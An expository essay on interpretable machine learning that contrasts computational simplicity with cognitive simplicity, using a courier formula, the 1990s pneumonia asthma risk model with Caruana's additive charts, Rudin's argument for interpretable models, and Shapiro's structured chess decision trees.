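# Cognitive simplicity and computational simplicity: why a simpler model can still be opaque to people

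## Two kinds of simplicity: for the machine and for the reader

Interpretable machine learning is the branch of computer science that tries to build models people can follow. A model here is a procedure that turns facts about a case into a prediction. For example, it might turn a patient's age and blood pressure into a risk of death, or a loan applicant's record into a score. Much of the field's advice is to prefer plain models, such as a short formula or a small flow chart, over large neural networks, because people can read the plain ones.

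That reason treats two properties as one. A model has computational simplicity if a machine needs few resources to store or run it, or if its mathematical form is plain. It has cognitive simplicity if a given person needs little mental effort to form, hold and use a correct idea of what it does. Popowski, Vasconcelos and colleagues (2026) argue in *People Can Accurately Predict Behavior of Complex Algorithms* that only cognitive simplicity matters for understanding, and that switching to a simpler architecture (the type and layout of a model) is "neither necessary nor sufficient" to produce it. Judging that claim requires some knowledge of the models, the ways of measuring simplicity, and the several things people mean by understanding.

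### One delivery round, four models

Suppose a courier firm wants to predict how many minutes a delivery round will take. For each round, it measures the distance in kilometres and counts the stops. One round might be 6 kilometres with 2 stops. These two quantities are features, the inputs that a model uses. Practitioners call a quantity computed from them, such as stops per kilometre, an engineered feature.

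A linear model multiplies each feature by a fixed number, its coefficient or weight, and adds up the results, usually with a constant. In general notation, f(X) = β + w₁X₁ + … + wₙXₙ. The firm's version might be:

minutes = 5 + 3 × distance + 4 × stops

For the example round, that makes 5 + 18 + 8 = 31 minutes. One more stop adds 4 minutes on any round. Räz (2024) singles out this property in *ML interpretability*, a philosopher's study of why plain models are readable, noting that anyone who knows how a linear model behaves at one point knows how it behaves everywhere.

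A decision tree makes a prediction through a branching series of tests. If a round is over 5 kilometres and has no more than 3 stops, it falls into a group whose past members averaged 30 minutes, so the tree predicts 30. The tree divides all possible rounds into regions and attaches one number to each, and nothing a reader learns about one region carries over to the next. Räz concludes that people grasp a linear model from the bottom up, starting with single effects, and a tree from the top down, starting with the whole partition. He looks for a mathematical property that could explain why both are readable but finds no useful one, because small trees are in general neither linear nor continuous nor monotone. The word "simple" therefore covers two different things even among the textbook examples of simple models.

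A generalized additive model, or GAM, adds up one curve per feature. The distance curve might rise by 4 minutes per kilometre for the first 4 kilometres, in town, and by 1 minute per kilometre after that, on the ring road. Six kilometres then add 18 minutes, and with 4 minutes per stop and the same constant, the total is again 31. A single number no longer describes the effect of distance, but a reader can still draw the curve and study it on its own, because the effect of distance does not depend on the number of stops.

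A neural network consists of layers of simple units whose weights the training procedure learns from data. A toy network for the courier might have two units. Unit P computes 2 × distance − stops − 4, and unit Q computes 3 × stops − distance + 3; each replaces a negative result with zero. The output is 10 + 2.5 × P + 2 × Q. For the example round, P is 6 and Q is 3, so the output is again 31. But the network has nine numbers, compared with three in the linear model, and none of the nine is the effect of an extra stop. An extra stop adds 3.5 minutes to this round but 6 minutes to a round of 1 kilometre with 1 stop, because P stays at zero there. Large language models have hundreds of billions of such weights.

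### Counting coefficients, nodes and seconds

The usual measures of computational simplicity are the number of parameters (the numbers that training sets), the depth (how many tests or layers lie between input and output), the running time, and the plainness of the formula. A model can be simple by one of these measures and complex by another. Lipton (2016), in *The Mythos of Model Interpretability*, notes that a decision tree's size can grow much faster than the length of the path through it. A tree ten tests deep can have 1,024 endpoints, but each case goes through only ten tests.

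*Interpretable ML Under the Microscope* (Billa, Orlandi and colleagues, 2026) compared sixteen interpretable methods on 216 datasets. It scored linear models by their number of non-zero coefficients and trees by their total number of nodes, and capped ordinary trees at a depth of six because deeper ones tend to have hundreds or thousands of nodes. One method searches for the smallest tree that still predicts well. It produced much sparser trees but took about a hundred times as long to train as the standard method, so a model that takes little storage can still take a lot of computation to find.

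Billa and colleagues treat these counts as bounds on the mental effort a reader needs. They measured no readers, and they say openly that no accepted measure of interpretability exists. For two trees built on the same features the substitution seems reasonable, since fewer nodes means less to read. It breaks down once the features themselves change. Let A be distance plus stops, and B distance minus stops. Then

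minutes = 5 + 3.5 × A − 0.5 × B

gives exactly the same prediction as the firm's first formula for every possible round. It has the same number of coefficients, the same form and practically the same running time. A dispatcher who wants to know what one more stop costs must now notice that A rises by one while B falls by one, and work out 3.5 + 0.5 to get back to 4 minutes. No count of parameters registers the difference.

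### Simple for whom, and for what

Cognitive simplicity always depends on the person. Broniatowski (2021), in *Psychological Foundations of Explainability and Interpretability in Artificial Intelligence*, a report for the US standards agency NIST, tells designers to ask "for whom?" before they call any output interpretable. In his example of a rain forecast, a meteorologist might recognise an approaching cold front from the forecasting model's coefficients, while a beachgoer learns from the same output only that there is essentially no chance of rain. The person and the model also have to share a vocabulary. *The Standard Interpretable Model* (2026) takes as a formal premise that if the user thinks an object is round, the model must classify it as round too, or the word "round" carries no reliable information between them.

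Simplicity for the reader also depends on the task. Psychologists and designers use the term mental model for the internal picture a person uses to predict how a system will behave. This picture can leave out most of the system's inner workings. As Popowski and colleagues remark, nobody needs to understand the thermodynamics of refrigeration to work a refrigerator's controls. A repair technician does need to understand some of it, so the same refrigerator can be simple for its owner and hard for the technician.

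Despite these differences, everyone has a limited working memory, the store that keeps information active while they think. Superbia-Guimarães and Cowan (2026), in *Colors, characters, locations, and shapes*, estimate from earlier experiments that it holds about three or four items at once. An item can be a chunk, which is several pieces of information that a person handles as one familiar unit. For example, someone who knows the company IBM can hold the letters I, B and M as one item instead of three.

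In the classic demonstration, described in *Perception in Chess*, Chase and Simon (1973) showed a master, a strong amateur and a beginner a position from the middle of a real chess game, with 24 to 26 pieces on the board. Each player looked for five seconds and then rebuilt the position from memory. The master placed about 16 pieces correctly, the amateur 8 and the beginner 4. When Chase and Simon scattered the pieces at random, the master's advantage disappeared, and all three players did worse than the beginner had done on real positions. A generally better memory would have helped the master on the random boards too. Chase and Simon favoured the explanation that the master saw familiar groups of four or five pieces and stored each group as one chunk.

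The study tested only three players, although its result on real positions matched earlier work by the Dutch psychologist Adriaan de Groot. The finding about random boards has needed correction. Sala and Gobet (2016), in *Experts' memory superiority for domain-specific random material generalizes across fields of expertise*, pooled 28 samples from chess, music, programming and other fields and found that experts recall even scrambled material modestly better than non-experts. The correlation between expertise and recall was 0.41, or 0.29 after an adjustment for studies that probably went unpublished. Chunks can explain this too, since shuffling leaves a few familiar groups by chance and experts recognize more of them.

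The number of parts in a model's formula can differ from the number of parts a reader has to keep in mind. An experienced dispatcher may treat "long round, few stops" as one thing, while a newcomer has to keep track of two features and two thresholds. But chunks add work for readers who don't know them yet. *An Evaluation of the Human-Interpretability of Explanation* (Lage, Chen and colleagues, 2019) reports experiments in which people worked with machine-made explanations. Newly defined concepts affected their performance more than repeated variables did. A designer who bundles five features into one new term shortens the formula but gives the reader a new concept to learn.

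### Lipton's three kinds of transparency

Lipton wrote his paper to challenge the habit of calling linear models interpretable without saying in what respect. He distinguishes three kinds of transparency. Simulatability means that a person can take the whole model's inputs and parameters and, in reasonable time, work through every calculation that leads to the prediction. Decomposability means that each input, parameter and calculation has its own intuitive meaning. Algorithmic transparency concerns the training procedure. Training provably converges to a unique solution for linear models, but there is no such guarantee in advance for deep neural networks.

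A model can have one kind and lack another, as variants of the courier example show.

| Model | Simulatability | Decomposability | Algorithmic transparency |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear, on distance and stops | yes | yes | yes |
| Linear, on A and B | yes | no | yes |
| Linear, on 5,000 plainly named features | no | yes | yes |
| Toy network with two units | yes | inputs only | no |

Anyone can run the toy network with pencil and paper in a minute, but nobody will do that with the 5,000-feature formula. Lipton therefore denies that linear models, rule lists and decision trees are intrinsically interpretable, since a large enough one can be less transparent than a compact neural network. He adds that linear models often need heavily engineered features to match a network's accuracy, and that this makes them less decomposable. A milder version of the view he criticized persists in Billa and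 colleagues, who assign each model type one of his three kinds of transparency as its main one, so that linear regression counts as decomposable and decision trees as simulatable. This is fair shorthand for small models with plain features.

Räz accepts most of this but draws a weaker conclusion. Every type of model becomes harder to grasp as the number of inputs grows, so size does not count against linear models in particular. He prefers to speak of degrees of interpretability, which decrease as a tree or formula gets longer. His view is compatible with the common intuition that a linear model is easier to read than a network of the same size on the same features. Lipton's argument does not address that intuition, and only experiments with readers could settle whether it is right.

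### Four things people call understanding

Researchers have used tests of understanding that measure different things. In *Conceptualizing understanding in explainable artificial intelligence (XAI)*, Speith, Crook and colleagues (2024) propose treating understanding as a set of abilities, including assessing an output, predicting it, intervening on the system and explaining it. They stress that a person can have a more demanding ability without having an easier one. Four tests matter most for judging simple models.

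The most common way to test whether people understand a model is to have them predict its outputs. In forward simulation, people predict the model's output for a new input. *Evaluating Explainable AI* (2020) also uses a counterfactual test, in which people see an input, the model's output and an explanation, then predict the output for an altered input. In that study, people's ratings of the explanations did not predict how much the explanations helped them in the counterfactual test. Asking people whether they find a model clear is therefore a poor substitute for testing them.

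Spotting a model's errors takes different knowledge from predicting its outputs. Anyone can see that an image classifier is wrong when it labels a person as a gorilla, an example Speith and colleagues use, but that doesn't enable them to predict its next label. Conversely, a dispatcher might predict the courier formula's outputs perfectly and never notice that it ignores traffic.

Explaining the mechanism takes more than calculating the result. A clerk can put numbers into the formula with A and B and get 31 without knowing why rounds take as long as they do. *Explainability Is in the Mind of the Beholder* (2021) makes the general point that replicating a transparent process does not imply understanding what lies behind it. People can also predict a model's output without understanding its mechanism at all. Popowski and colleagues observe that most people could say how a large language model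 would answer if asked whether a given post is about politics, though they know nothing about its weights.

Finally, people use models to learn about the world. Räz distinguishes understanding of a model, which is knowing what function it computes, from understanding with a model, which is using it to learn about what the data describe. Lipton gives an example where a person could have the first without the second. In a linear model of flu risk, the weight on vaccination may be positive or negative depending on whether the features also include old age, infancy and weak immunity. Someone could read the model correctly and still wrongly conclude that the vaccine causes flu. Using a simple type of model doesn't prevent this error, because it comes from the choice of features.

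### What would count against the claim

The claim by Popowski and colleagues has two parts, and different evidence bears on each. Their experiment on social media feeds tests understanding as the ability to predict, but one can ask the same question about any of the four abilities.

The "not sufficient" half of the claim is that a model can be simple by the usual computational measures and still be hard for its readers to understand. One well-documented case supports this, provided that the readers were the intended ones, had the model in front of them and had a fair amount of time. To refute it, someone would have to show that readers pass the relevant test whenever the architecture is simple, across different features and levels of expertise. An easy way to avoid the conclusion is to reserve the word "simple" for models with few and familiar features that people do in fact follow. Simplicity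 would then guarantee understanding by definition, but the word would be useless to anyone who has to choose a model before testing it on people.

The "not necessary" half of the claim is that people can understand a model whose architecture is complex. Evidence that people can accurately predict a large neural network's outputs, known as forward simulation, would support it. Evidence that people fail with complex models however familiar the concept, or that they succeed only on easy cases, would refute it. A sceptic could also object that a network whose behaviour fits one familiar idea is computing a simple function in a complicated way. But this objection accepts that people can understand a model with a complex architecture, which is what the advice to simplify told people to avoid.

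Switching to a simpler model could improve understanding nine times out of ten and still be neither necessary nor sufficient for it, so a few striking failures cannot show that the usual advice to use simpler models is bad. Judging that advice requires knowing how often simpler models help, which readers they help, and with what tasks. The clearest evidence would come from comparisons that change the architecture but keep the features, readers and task the same. Otherwise, nobody can tell whether an improvement came from the simpler formula or from simpler inputs.

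## A pneumonia risk model that doctors could read

The best-known case for simple models comes from a medical project in the mid-1990s. Researchers at several institutions tested whether machine learning could predict which pneumonia patients would die. Hospitals could then admit the high-risk patients and treat the rest at home, which costs less and is safer for people who don't need a hospital bed.

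Neural networks predicted best, reaching an AUC of 0.86 on one set of records, compared with 0.77 for logistic regression, a linear model that converts its total into a probability. The AUC is the chance that a model gives a higher risk to a randomly chosen patient who died than to a randomly chosen survivor, so 0.5 is no better than guessing and 1 is perfect. The project's researchers nevertheless rejected the networks as too risky for real patients and chose logistic regression. *Intelligible Models for HealthCare* (Caruana, Lou and colleagues, 2015) explains why, and then describes a model meant to remove the need for such a choice.

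### A rule that asthma protects

The team had also trained a system that produced if-then rules. According to one of its rules, pneumonia patients with a history of asthma had a lower risk of dying than other patients. Asthma actually makes pneumonia more dangerous, but the pattern in the records was real. Hospitals usually sent asthmatics with pneumonia straight to intensive care, and the treatment worked so well that fewer of them died. If a hospital used this rule to decide whom to send home, it would deny asthmatics the care that had lowered their risk.

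Testing on new patients from the same hospitals would not have exposed the fault. Those patients had received the same care, so a model would have scored better by treating asthma as protective.

The researchers assumed that the neural networks had learned the pattern too. They knew several ways to repair it, such as dropping the asthma feature or retraining without asthmatics, but they could not find out what else the networks had learned. For instance, if pregnant women had also received aggressive treatment, a network might recommend sending them home. Logistic regression had also learned the asthma pattern, but as a single negative weight, which anyone could change to zero or to a positive number.

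### Fifty-six charts

Two decades later, Caruana and colleagues returned to one of the project's datasets with a generalized additive model. The dataset covered 14,199 patients, of whom 1,542 died, and described each patient by 46 features, including age, heart rate, blood tests and X-ray findings. The researchers trained the model on 9,847 patients and tested it on the other 4,352.

The training procedure first fitted one curve per feature. It then searched the 1,035 possible pairs of features for combinations that explained what the curves had missed, and kept ten. The result was 46 single-feature charts and ten heat maps, which add up to a risk score:

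score = constant + f₁(x₁) + … + f₄₆(x₄₆) + ten pair terms

The score is in log-odds, and the probability of death is 1 / (1 + e^(−score)). A patient with average risk has a score of about −2.2, which means a 10% chance of dying. Being 86 years old adds 0.35 and raises that chance to about 14%, while being under 50 subtracts about 0.25 and lowers it to about 8%.

The same paper also used the method on a much larger problem, predicting which patients would return to hospital within 30 days. Random forests and LogitBoost each combine many decision trees and are hard to read. The AUCs on both tasks were as follows:

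| Model | Pneumonia deaths | Readmissions |
|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression | 0.8432 | 0.7523 |
| Random forest | 0.8460 | 0.7671 |
| LogitBoost | 0.8493 | 0.7835 |
| Additive, curves only | 0.8542 | 0.7795 |
| Additive, curves and pairs | 0.8576 | 0.7833 |

The readable additive model came first on one task and practically tied for first on the other. The table doesn't include a neural network, but neural networks in the 1990s had beaten logistic regression by about 0.02 on these pneumonia records, and the additive model recovered most of that lead. The comparison dates from 2015 and doesn't cover methods invented since.

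The asthma chart again showed a lower risk. An expert can delete such a term or redraw it so that asthma raises the score. Deleting a term doesn't change the average prediction, because the procedure centres every term on zero across the training patients. The charts also showed lower risk for patients with chronic lung disease and for those with a history of chest pain. Caruana and colleagues suspected that the cause was again earlier and more aggressive care. The 1990s project had not recognized either problem. These two findings are better evidence for the method than the asthma term, which the researchers already knew to look for.

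Editing the model has limits. Caruana and colleagues warn that the curves describe correlations, and that adding or removing a feature and retraining would change the remaining curves. If someone dropped asthma and retrained, the chronic lung disease term might absorb part of the same pattern. Redrawing the chart by hand avoids this, but the new value then comes from a doctor's judgement, not the data. The researchers also interpreted the charts themselves, with help from two physicians on the pneumonia data and model, and did not measure how many other doctors would have noticed anything wrong.

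### Rudin's case for interpretable models

Rudin (2018), in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions*, turns this kind of experience into a general argument. She objects to keeping a black box, a model that is secret or too complicated to follow, and adding a post-hoc explanation from a second, simpler model. She argues that such an explanation must be wrong somewhere, because if it matched the original everywhere, nobody would need the original. If it agrees with the black box in 90% of cases, it is wrong in the other 10%, and the user can't tell which cases those are.

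An explanation can also match a model's predictions but misdescribe how the model reached them. Rudin's example is COMPAS, a commercial tool that American courts use to estimate whether a defendant will be arrested again. The news organization ProPublica approximated its scores with a linear model that included race, and concluded that COMPAS depended on race. Rudin replies that age and criminal history are correlated with race in the data, so a formula containing race could reproduce the scores even if COMPAS never used race.

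Her second claim is that readable models are often as accurate as opaque ones. She makes this claim mainly about data that fits in a table and has features that mean something to people. On records from Broward County, Florida, a list of three rules made correct and mistaken predictions at rates similar to those of COMPAS, which uses more than 130 factors. The list predicts an arrest within two years for men aged 18 to 20, for people aged 21 to 23 with two or three prior offences, and for anyone with more than three. Using fewer inputs also reduces clerical errors. If staff mistype one entry in a hundred, most forms with 130 entries will contain a mistake.

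Readability can even improve accuracy. When Rudin worked on predicting failures in New York City's electrical grid, the performance of different algorithms varied by at most 1% on a fixed dataset. The larger gains came from interpreting the results, finding errors in the data and reprocessing it. She reports that she has never found a high-stakes problem that required a black box. This is one researcher's experience, though it covers healthcare, criminal justice, energy and credit.

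Her third claim is that interpretability has to suit the domain. A short formula is useful for a table of medical records, but limiting a model to a few pixels makes no sense for photographs. For images, she describes neural networks that compare parts of a picture with parts of training examples, such as the head or throat of a sparrow, and classify the picture by the similarities. She counts these networks as interpretable because the comparisons are the model's actual calculation. She asks for a model whose calculation people can follow, and a simple architecture is one way to get it, so her position is less opposed to that of Popowski and colleagues than it may seem.

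### Why a simple model often exists

It may seem lucky that three rules can match 130 factors. Semenova, Rudin and Parr (2019), in *A Study in Rashomon Curves and Volumes*, offer a mathematical reason to expect it. They start from the observation that many different models often fit the same data about equally well. The statistician Leo Breiman named this the Rashomon effect, after the film in which four characters give conflicting accounts of one crime. For a class of candidate models F, the Rashomon set contains every model whose error L is within a small margin θ of the best:

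L(f) ≤ L(best) + θ

Suppose 1% of 100,000 candidate models are in this set of good models, and the simple models are 526 candidates picked at random. The chance that all 526 fall outside the set is about 0.99⁵²⁶, or half a percent, so at least one simple model is almost certainly good. If only 0.1% of the candidates were good, there would need to be about 5,000 simple models for the same chance of including a good one.

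Nobody chooses simple models at random, as the three authors admit. A second theorem drops the random draw and instead assumes that every good complex model has a simple model close to it, and that a small change to a model changes its error only slightly. Under these conditions, a large Rashomon set must contain several simple models.

Semenova and colleagues tested the idea on 38 public datasets with five algorithms, from logistic regression to random forests. To estimate what share of models was good, they sampled 250,000 decision trees at a time, each seven tests deep. Where the share was largest, all five algorithms performed similarly, within about 5%, and did nearly as well on new data. But even the largest shares were only around 10⁻³⁷ percent, because there are so many possible trees. The 1% in the example illustrates the reasoning but is far larger than the shares they found. In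 practice, the argument depends on simple models being well spread among the complex ones, which they acknowledge is hard to check for most methods and datasets.

*Interpretable Machine Learning* (2021) turns the finding into a rule of thumb. If several different algorithms perform about equally well, a simple model may exist and is worth looking for. The pneumonia results fit this rule, with a difference of only 0.014 between the best and worst AUC. The rule can fail, because on some of the 38 datasets the algorithms had similar scores but only a tiny share of models were good.

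Medicine and criminal justice seem to suit simple models. Semenova, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *A Path to Simpler Models Starts With Noise*, attribute this to randomness in the outcomes. For example, whether someone commits another crime may depend on whether they find a job, which court records don't contain. Such noise leads flexible models to fit chance patterns in the training data, so they do poorly on held-out cases. Analysts notice this and switch to a simpler class of models, in which a larger share of the models are good. When the researchers added noise to real datasets, the standard procedure for choosing a decision tree's depth selected shallower trees.

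In the 2019 proofs about random draws, though, "simpler" only means that a model comes from a smaller class, whether or not people can read it. The courier's formula on distance and stops and its rewritten version on A and B make identical predictions, so if one is in the Rashomon set, the other is too. The set contains readable models along with unreadable versions of them. Rudin sees an advantage in this variety, because domain experts can choose the model they find interpretable. People have to make that choice because it can't be derived from the mathematics.

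### Recent tests, and new hospitals

The accuracy claim has held up reasonably well. In their 2026 comparison of sixteen readable methods, Billa and colleagues included Explainable Boosting Machines, a current form of Caruana's additive models. These and a method that searches for short formulas were the best at predicting quantities. No method was consistently best at predicting yes-or-no outcomes such as death. Billa and colleagues compared readable models only with one another, but they cite an earlier study by Kruschel and colleagues that they consider strong evidence against a trade-off between readability and accuracy.

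In *Why Linear Models Can Still Work in a Complex and Changing World*, Lin, Hou and colleagues (2026) study how well a model predicts when it is moved to a different hospital or period. Suppose a flexible model learns a bend in a risk curve at one hospital, and at the next hospital the true bend has the same shape but only 40% of the height. The flexible model is then off by 60% of the original height, while a model that ignores the bend is off by 40%, so the simpler model predicts better. If the bend keeps more than half its height, the flexible model predicts better. Lin and colleagues prove this for squared error, assuming that the inputs have the same distribution in both places and the linear part of the relationship stays the same.

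They add that a linear model offers no protection when the relationship that changes is linear, as the asthma pattern was. Asthma was a yes-or-no feature with a single weight, and logistic regression learned the wrong sign for it, just as the rule system did. The simple form did not prevent the error, although it made the error visible.

### Form, vocabulary or expertise

The model's additive form helped people spot the error. Räz argues that such models are readable because they combine a formula that keeps the features separate with a plot for each one. He finds that they become less readable when the curves are more complicated or when the model includes interactions between features.

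The ten pair terms make the pneumonia model harder to read. Age has its own curve, but it also appears in heat maps with cancer and with breathing rate. Risk rises with age among patients without cancer, but among those with cancer, the heat map shows the highest risk for the youngest. Someone who reads only the age curve will misjudge a young cancer patient's risk.

A model's size also affects how easily people can understand it. The readmission model has the same form but 3,956 features and more than 4,000 terms. Rather than try to examine the whole model, Caruana and colleagues showed the six terms that added most to the risk for each of three patients. This helps explain those predictions but would not reveal a faulty term that affects other patients.

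However, an if-then rule, a regression weight and a chart all exposed the asthma problem, so the additive form was not essential for finding it. Each has a separate part labelled "asthma" that raises or lowers the predicted risk, and the label mattered as much as the separation. If the designers had merged asthma, wheezing and chronic lung disease into one "respiratory index", the formula would have been shorter, but nobody could have seen that asthma in particular had the wrong sign.

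Readers also needed medical knowledge to check the model. Many people would find it odd that asthma lowered a patient's predicted risk of dying from pneumonia, but few could judge the curve for blood urea nitrogen, a waste product that the kidneys remove. A doctor would recognize that the curve's rise at high levels makes sense, because 10 to 20 is normal and levels above 30 may indicate kidney damage or heart failure. A reader without this knowledge can accept a misleading coefficient or curve without questioning it.

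To read some charts, doctors had to understand the records as well as medicine. For heart rate, 91% of patients had the value zero, because the hospitals had not measured it or had assumed it was normal. No patient had a recorded rate between 40 and 120, the range that includes almost every healthy adult, but the curve still runs through it. Caruana and colleagues discovered this when they looked into the curve's odd shape. A reader who did not check might have looked up a heart rate of 80 and trusted the answer.

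The pneumonia case is good evidence that a simple model, familiar features and expert readers can together uncover an error that is not visible in accuracy scores. We can't tell from it how much each of the three contributed, because nobody showed the same curves to different readers or with different labels.

### Data scientists and the same kind of chart

Kaur, Nori, Caruana and colleagues (2020), in *Interpreting Interpretability*, studied how data scientists use two interpretability tools. One was a software package for additive models like Caruana's, and the other was SHAP, a post-hoc method that divides a single prediction into a contribution from each feature. The researchers planted common faults in the data, such as missing ages filled in with the average, and watched 11 data scientists use the tools on a model of people's incomes. They then surveyed 197 data scientists.

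Participants trusted the tools too much and misused them, and few could accurately describe what the charts showed. Some took a polished chart as a reason to believe the model was sound. They had technical training, and features such as age and education were familiar to everyone, so unfamiliar vocabulary and a lack of mathematics are poor explanations for the failure. People may also be unwilling to make the mental effort to work through dozens of curves.

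The study counts against the idea that a readable form is enough. It can't show that readable models are no help, because it did not compare additive models with black boxes that came without any explanation. Unlike an analyst with a practice dataset, the pneumonia researchers had a specific medical expectation to check each chart against, and they knew that patients could die if they missed something.

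## A chess decision tree that experts could not follow

In a much older case, from chess, people could not read the model even though its features were familiar. In the late 1970s Donald Michie, a pioneer of artificial intelligence in Britain, set the computer scientist Ross Quinlan a problem about endgames, positions with only a few pieces left. Quinlan had to find a way to tell, from patterns on the board alone, whether the side with a knight would lose to the side with a rook within a fixed number of moves. He responded with ID3, a program that builds decision trees from examples.

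For one chess endgame, ID3 built a decision tree from the complete set of positions. The tree was always right and ran efficiently, but chess experts could not understand it. Gaines, in *Structured and Unstructured Induction with EDAGs*, quotes Quinlan's account, in which Michie says the experts did not find even scattered glimmers of meaning in the tree and calls the result "just a total blackout". Quinlan and Michie both thought that such a tree does not qualify as knowledge. Michie applied a similar standard to expert systems, which are programs meant to do a specialist's job. He wrote that a program that makes good decisions but cannot explain them in terms the specialist can relate to may be valuable software, but is not an expert system.

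The story is second-hand, and Quinlan's account omits the tree's size, the number of experts and the time they spent on it. Other chess trees from the same years are much better documented, so it is easier to examine why they were hard to read.

### Choosing a test by counting

Quinlan (1986), in *Induction of Decision Trees*, explains ID3 with a small example. Of 14 Saturday mornings, 9 suit some activity and 5 do not. Each has four features: outlook, temperature, humidity and wind. ID3 first measures how mixed a group is. For p cases of one class and n of the other, the measure is

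I(p, n) = −(p/(p+n)) log₂(p/(p+n)) − (n/(p+n)) log₂(n/(p+n))

This is 0 bits if all the cases belong to one class and 1 bit if they split evenly between two. For 9 cases in one class and 5 in the other, it is 0.940 bits.

The program then tries each feature. Outlook divides the mornings into five sunny ones (2 suitable, 3 not), five rainy ones (3 suitable, 2 not) and four overcast ones, all suitable. The first two groups score 0.971 each and the third scores 0, so their average, weighted by group size, is 0.694. Testing the outlook therefore gains 0.940 − 0.694 = 0.246 bits. Humidity gains 0.151, wind 0.048 and temperature 0.029. ID3 therefore puts outlook at the top of the tree and repeats the calculation inside each group that is still mixed.

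This calculation uses only counts, so ID3 would build the same tree if the features' names were replaced with nonsense words. ID3 has no information about which features belong to one idea, and it chooses tests separately in each branch. Tests that a chess player would consider together can therefore end up far apart in the tree.

ID3 also selects features regardless of whether they help people understand the result. In one endgame, chess players supplied "White is in checkmate" as a feature, but ID3 left it out because other features already gave the right answer for those positions. The tree classified the positions correctly, but anyone reading it to find out why would have found reasons other than checkmate.

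### Splitting the problem into named parts

That endgame comes from Shapiro (1983), in *The Role of Structured Induction in Expert Systems*, a doctoral thesis from Michie's circle in Edinburgh. Shapiro wanted "brain-compatible" trees, meaning that a person could understand them and could check them by applying them mentally to any case. His method, structured induction, has experts divide the problem before ID3 processes any examples.

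An expert first names the considerations that matter most. A programmer can code some of them directly, such as whether a king is in check. The expert breaks the others into simpler considerations until every item at the bottom is easy to code. Then they work upwards. For each subproblem, the expert supplies example positions, ID3 builds a small tree from them, and the expert tries the tree on new positions. If it gets one wrong, the expert adds that position to the examples and ID3 rebuilds the tree. If two positions have identical features but different outcomes, either the expert has misjudged one of them or a feature is faulty or missing. The finished tree gets a meaningful name and serves as a single feature one level up.

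Shapiro's main test was king and pawn against king and rook. The white pawn stands one step from the last row, where it can become a queen, and White is to move. There are 209,718 legal positions of this kind, and White wins 129,825 of them. None of the chess books he consulted covered this case. His solution has nine trees on four levels. The top one asks five questions in order:

| Question | If yes | Positions settled |
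|---|---|---|
| Can White safely capture the rook? | won | 21,391 |
| Is there a simple delay to promoting the pawn? | not won | 43,663 |
| Does a black piece control the promotion square? | not won | 36,081 |
| Is White in stalemate (no legal move)? | not won | 48 |
| Does Black have a good delayed skewer? | not won | 101 |
| No to all five | won | 108,434 |

In a skewer, the rook attacks the king along a line and takes the piece behind it when the king moves away. The skewer is delayed if Black has to give another check first. The questions about delayed skewers and simple delays each stand for a further tree. The tree for simple delays leads to separate trees for a threat of checkmate, a white king on the promotion square, a white king in check, and a double attack on the king and the new queen.

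After four weeks of work by people who were far from expert players, the trees misclassified 1,918 positions. Over several more rounds, Danny Kopec, a chess master, supplied positions meant to make the trees fail, which reduced the errors to 15. Shapiro corrected those in under two hours once he could compare the trees with a complete table of outcomes. He could see which feature had gone wrong because the trees' reasoning was printed as a series of questions and answers.

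Two rules of thumb kept the parts small. No tree could use more than seven features, and no feature should need more than a screenful of code. When one feature grew to 55 lines, Shapiro turned it into a subproblem with five features of its own. The new version was more complex by line count, at 61 lines, but he found it easier to understand.

### Length, features or grouping

The obvious possible reason the experts could not follow the tree is its size. Quinlan reports a correct tree of about 150 nodes for one chess problem, in which 49 yes-or-no features described 1.4 million positions, and a tree of 48 nodes for a simpler problem. Few people could keep 150 nodes in mind.

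Shapiro's results help separate the effect of a tree's length from other causes of opacity. Once he had the 36 basic features for the rook endgame, he ran ordinary ID3 on all of them at once, without dividing the problem into subproblems, and generated 50 different trees. Every tree classified all 209,718 positions correctly. They averaged 95.6 nodes, compared with 108 in the nine grouped trees (Gaines counts 122), and took about 15% less computation to run on average. Yet Shapiro judged that only the grouped trees met his standard of understandability.

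If he was right, neither total length nor unfamiliar features can explain the difference, since the readable version was longer and used the same basic features. It differed in how it grouped them. A reader of the grouped version deals with at most seven features at a time, and most of the trees are simple chains in which each test settles some positions and passes the rest to the next test. Each chain also has a name that means something to a chess player, so a reader can treat it as a single unit at the level above. Shapiro concluded that people can process a tree if it is a chain of no more than about seven tests.

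Unlike the pneumonia case, this comparison keeps the features, the task and the type of model the same. Its weakness is that Shapiro, who had designed the grouped version, judged the two versions himself and tested neither on readers.

Features alone can still make a tree opaque. Shapiro also worked on the king and pawn against king endgame, which has 83,622 positions. He had a complete table of outcomes from the start, and whenever a tree failed on a few positions, his team could adjust a feature's definition until the failure disappeared. The resulting trees were chains too, but he found them harder to understand than those for the rook endgame, because many features had become "cumbersome and internally opaque". In the rook endgame, an expert had to approve every feature, which discouraged such patches.

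Michie called the range of what people can manage the human window. A rule within the window has few enough patterns to remember and takes few enough steps to apply. A program can look up an answer or work it out, and people have narrow limits on both. Nobody could memorize a table of 209,718 verdicts, although using it takes no calculation. A search through every sequence of moves needs almost no stored knowledge, but by Shapiro's estimate it could visit more than 8³⁸ positions.

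Staying inside the window may mean giving up some accuracy. One of Shapiro's trees is for working out whether a pawn can safely reach the last row without its own king moving. Dropping two features that handle special cases would shrink the tree from 17 nodes to 13, and it would still be right in 99.998% of positions. Shapiro suggested that people might do better with a simpler rule like this and deal with the exceptions some other way.

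### Rules with exceptions

Gaines thought the tree format was partly to blame. A tree has to repeat a group of tests in every branch where they matter. His program, Induct, instead uses a default with exceptions, which can have exceptions of their own.

He demonstrated this on a small rook-against-knight problem with 647 cases and seven features. ID3's tree for it has 20 endpoints and repeats the same distance tests in several places. Induct's version is a default with three nested exceptions. By default, the knight's side is safe. It is lost if the black king, the rook and the knight are in line, the rook bears on both of the others, and either the black king is at distance 3 from the knight or the knight is at distance 1 from the white king. Even then, it is safe if the black king is at distance 1 from the rook, unless the rook is also at distance 1 from the white king, in which case it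 is lost. The default accounts for 603 cases and the three exceptions, in order, for 30, 10 and 4.

This rule is far shorter than the tree, but a reader has to keep track of three nested exceptions. Gaines himself found a diagram of the rule clearer than the sentence.

Gaines then applied Induct to Shapiro's rook endgame, where the 36 features reduce the 209,718 positions to 3,196 distinct combinations. Without any grouping by experts, the program produced a structure whose upper part closely resembled the one he had derived from Shapiro's nine trees, though the rarer exceptions differed. He concluded that the experts' knowledge lay mainly in their choice of features and less in how they had divided the problem.

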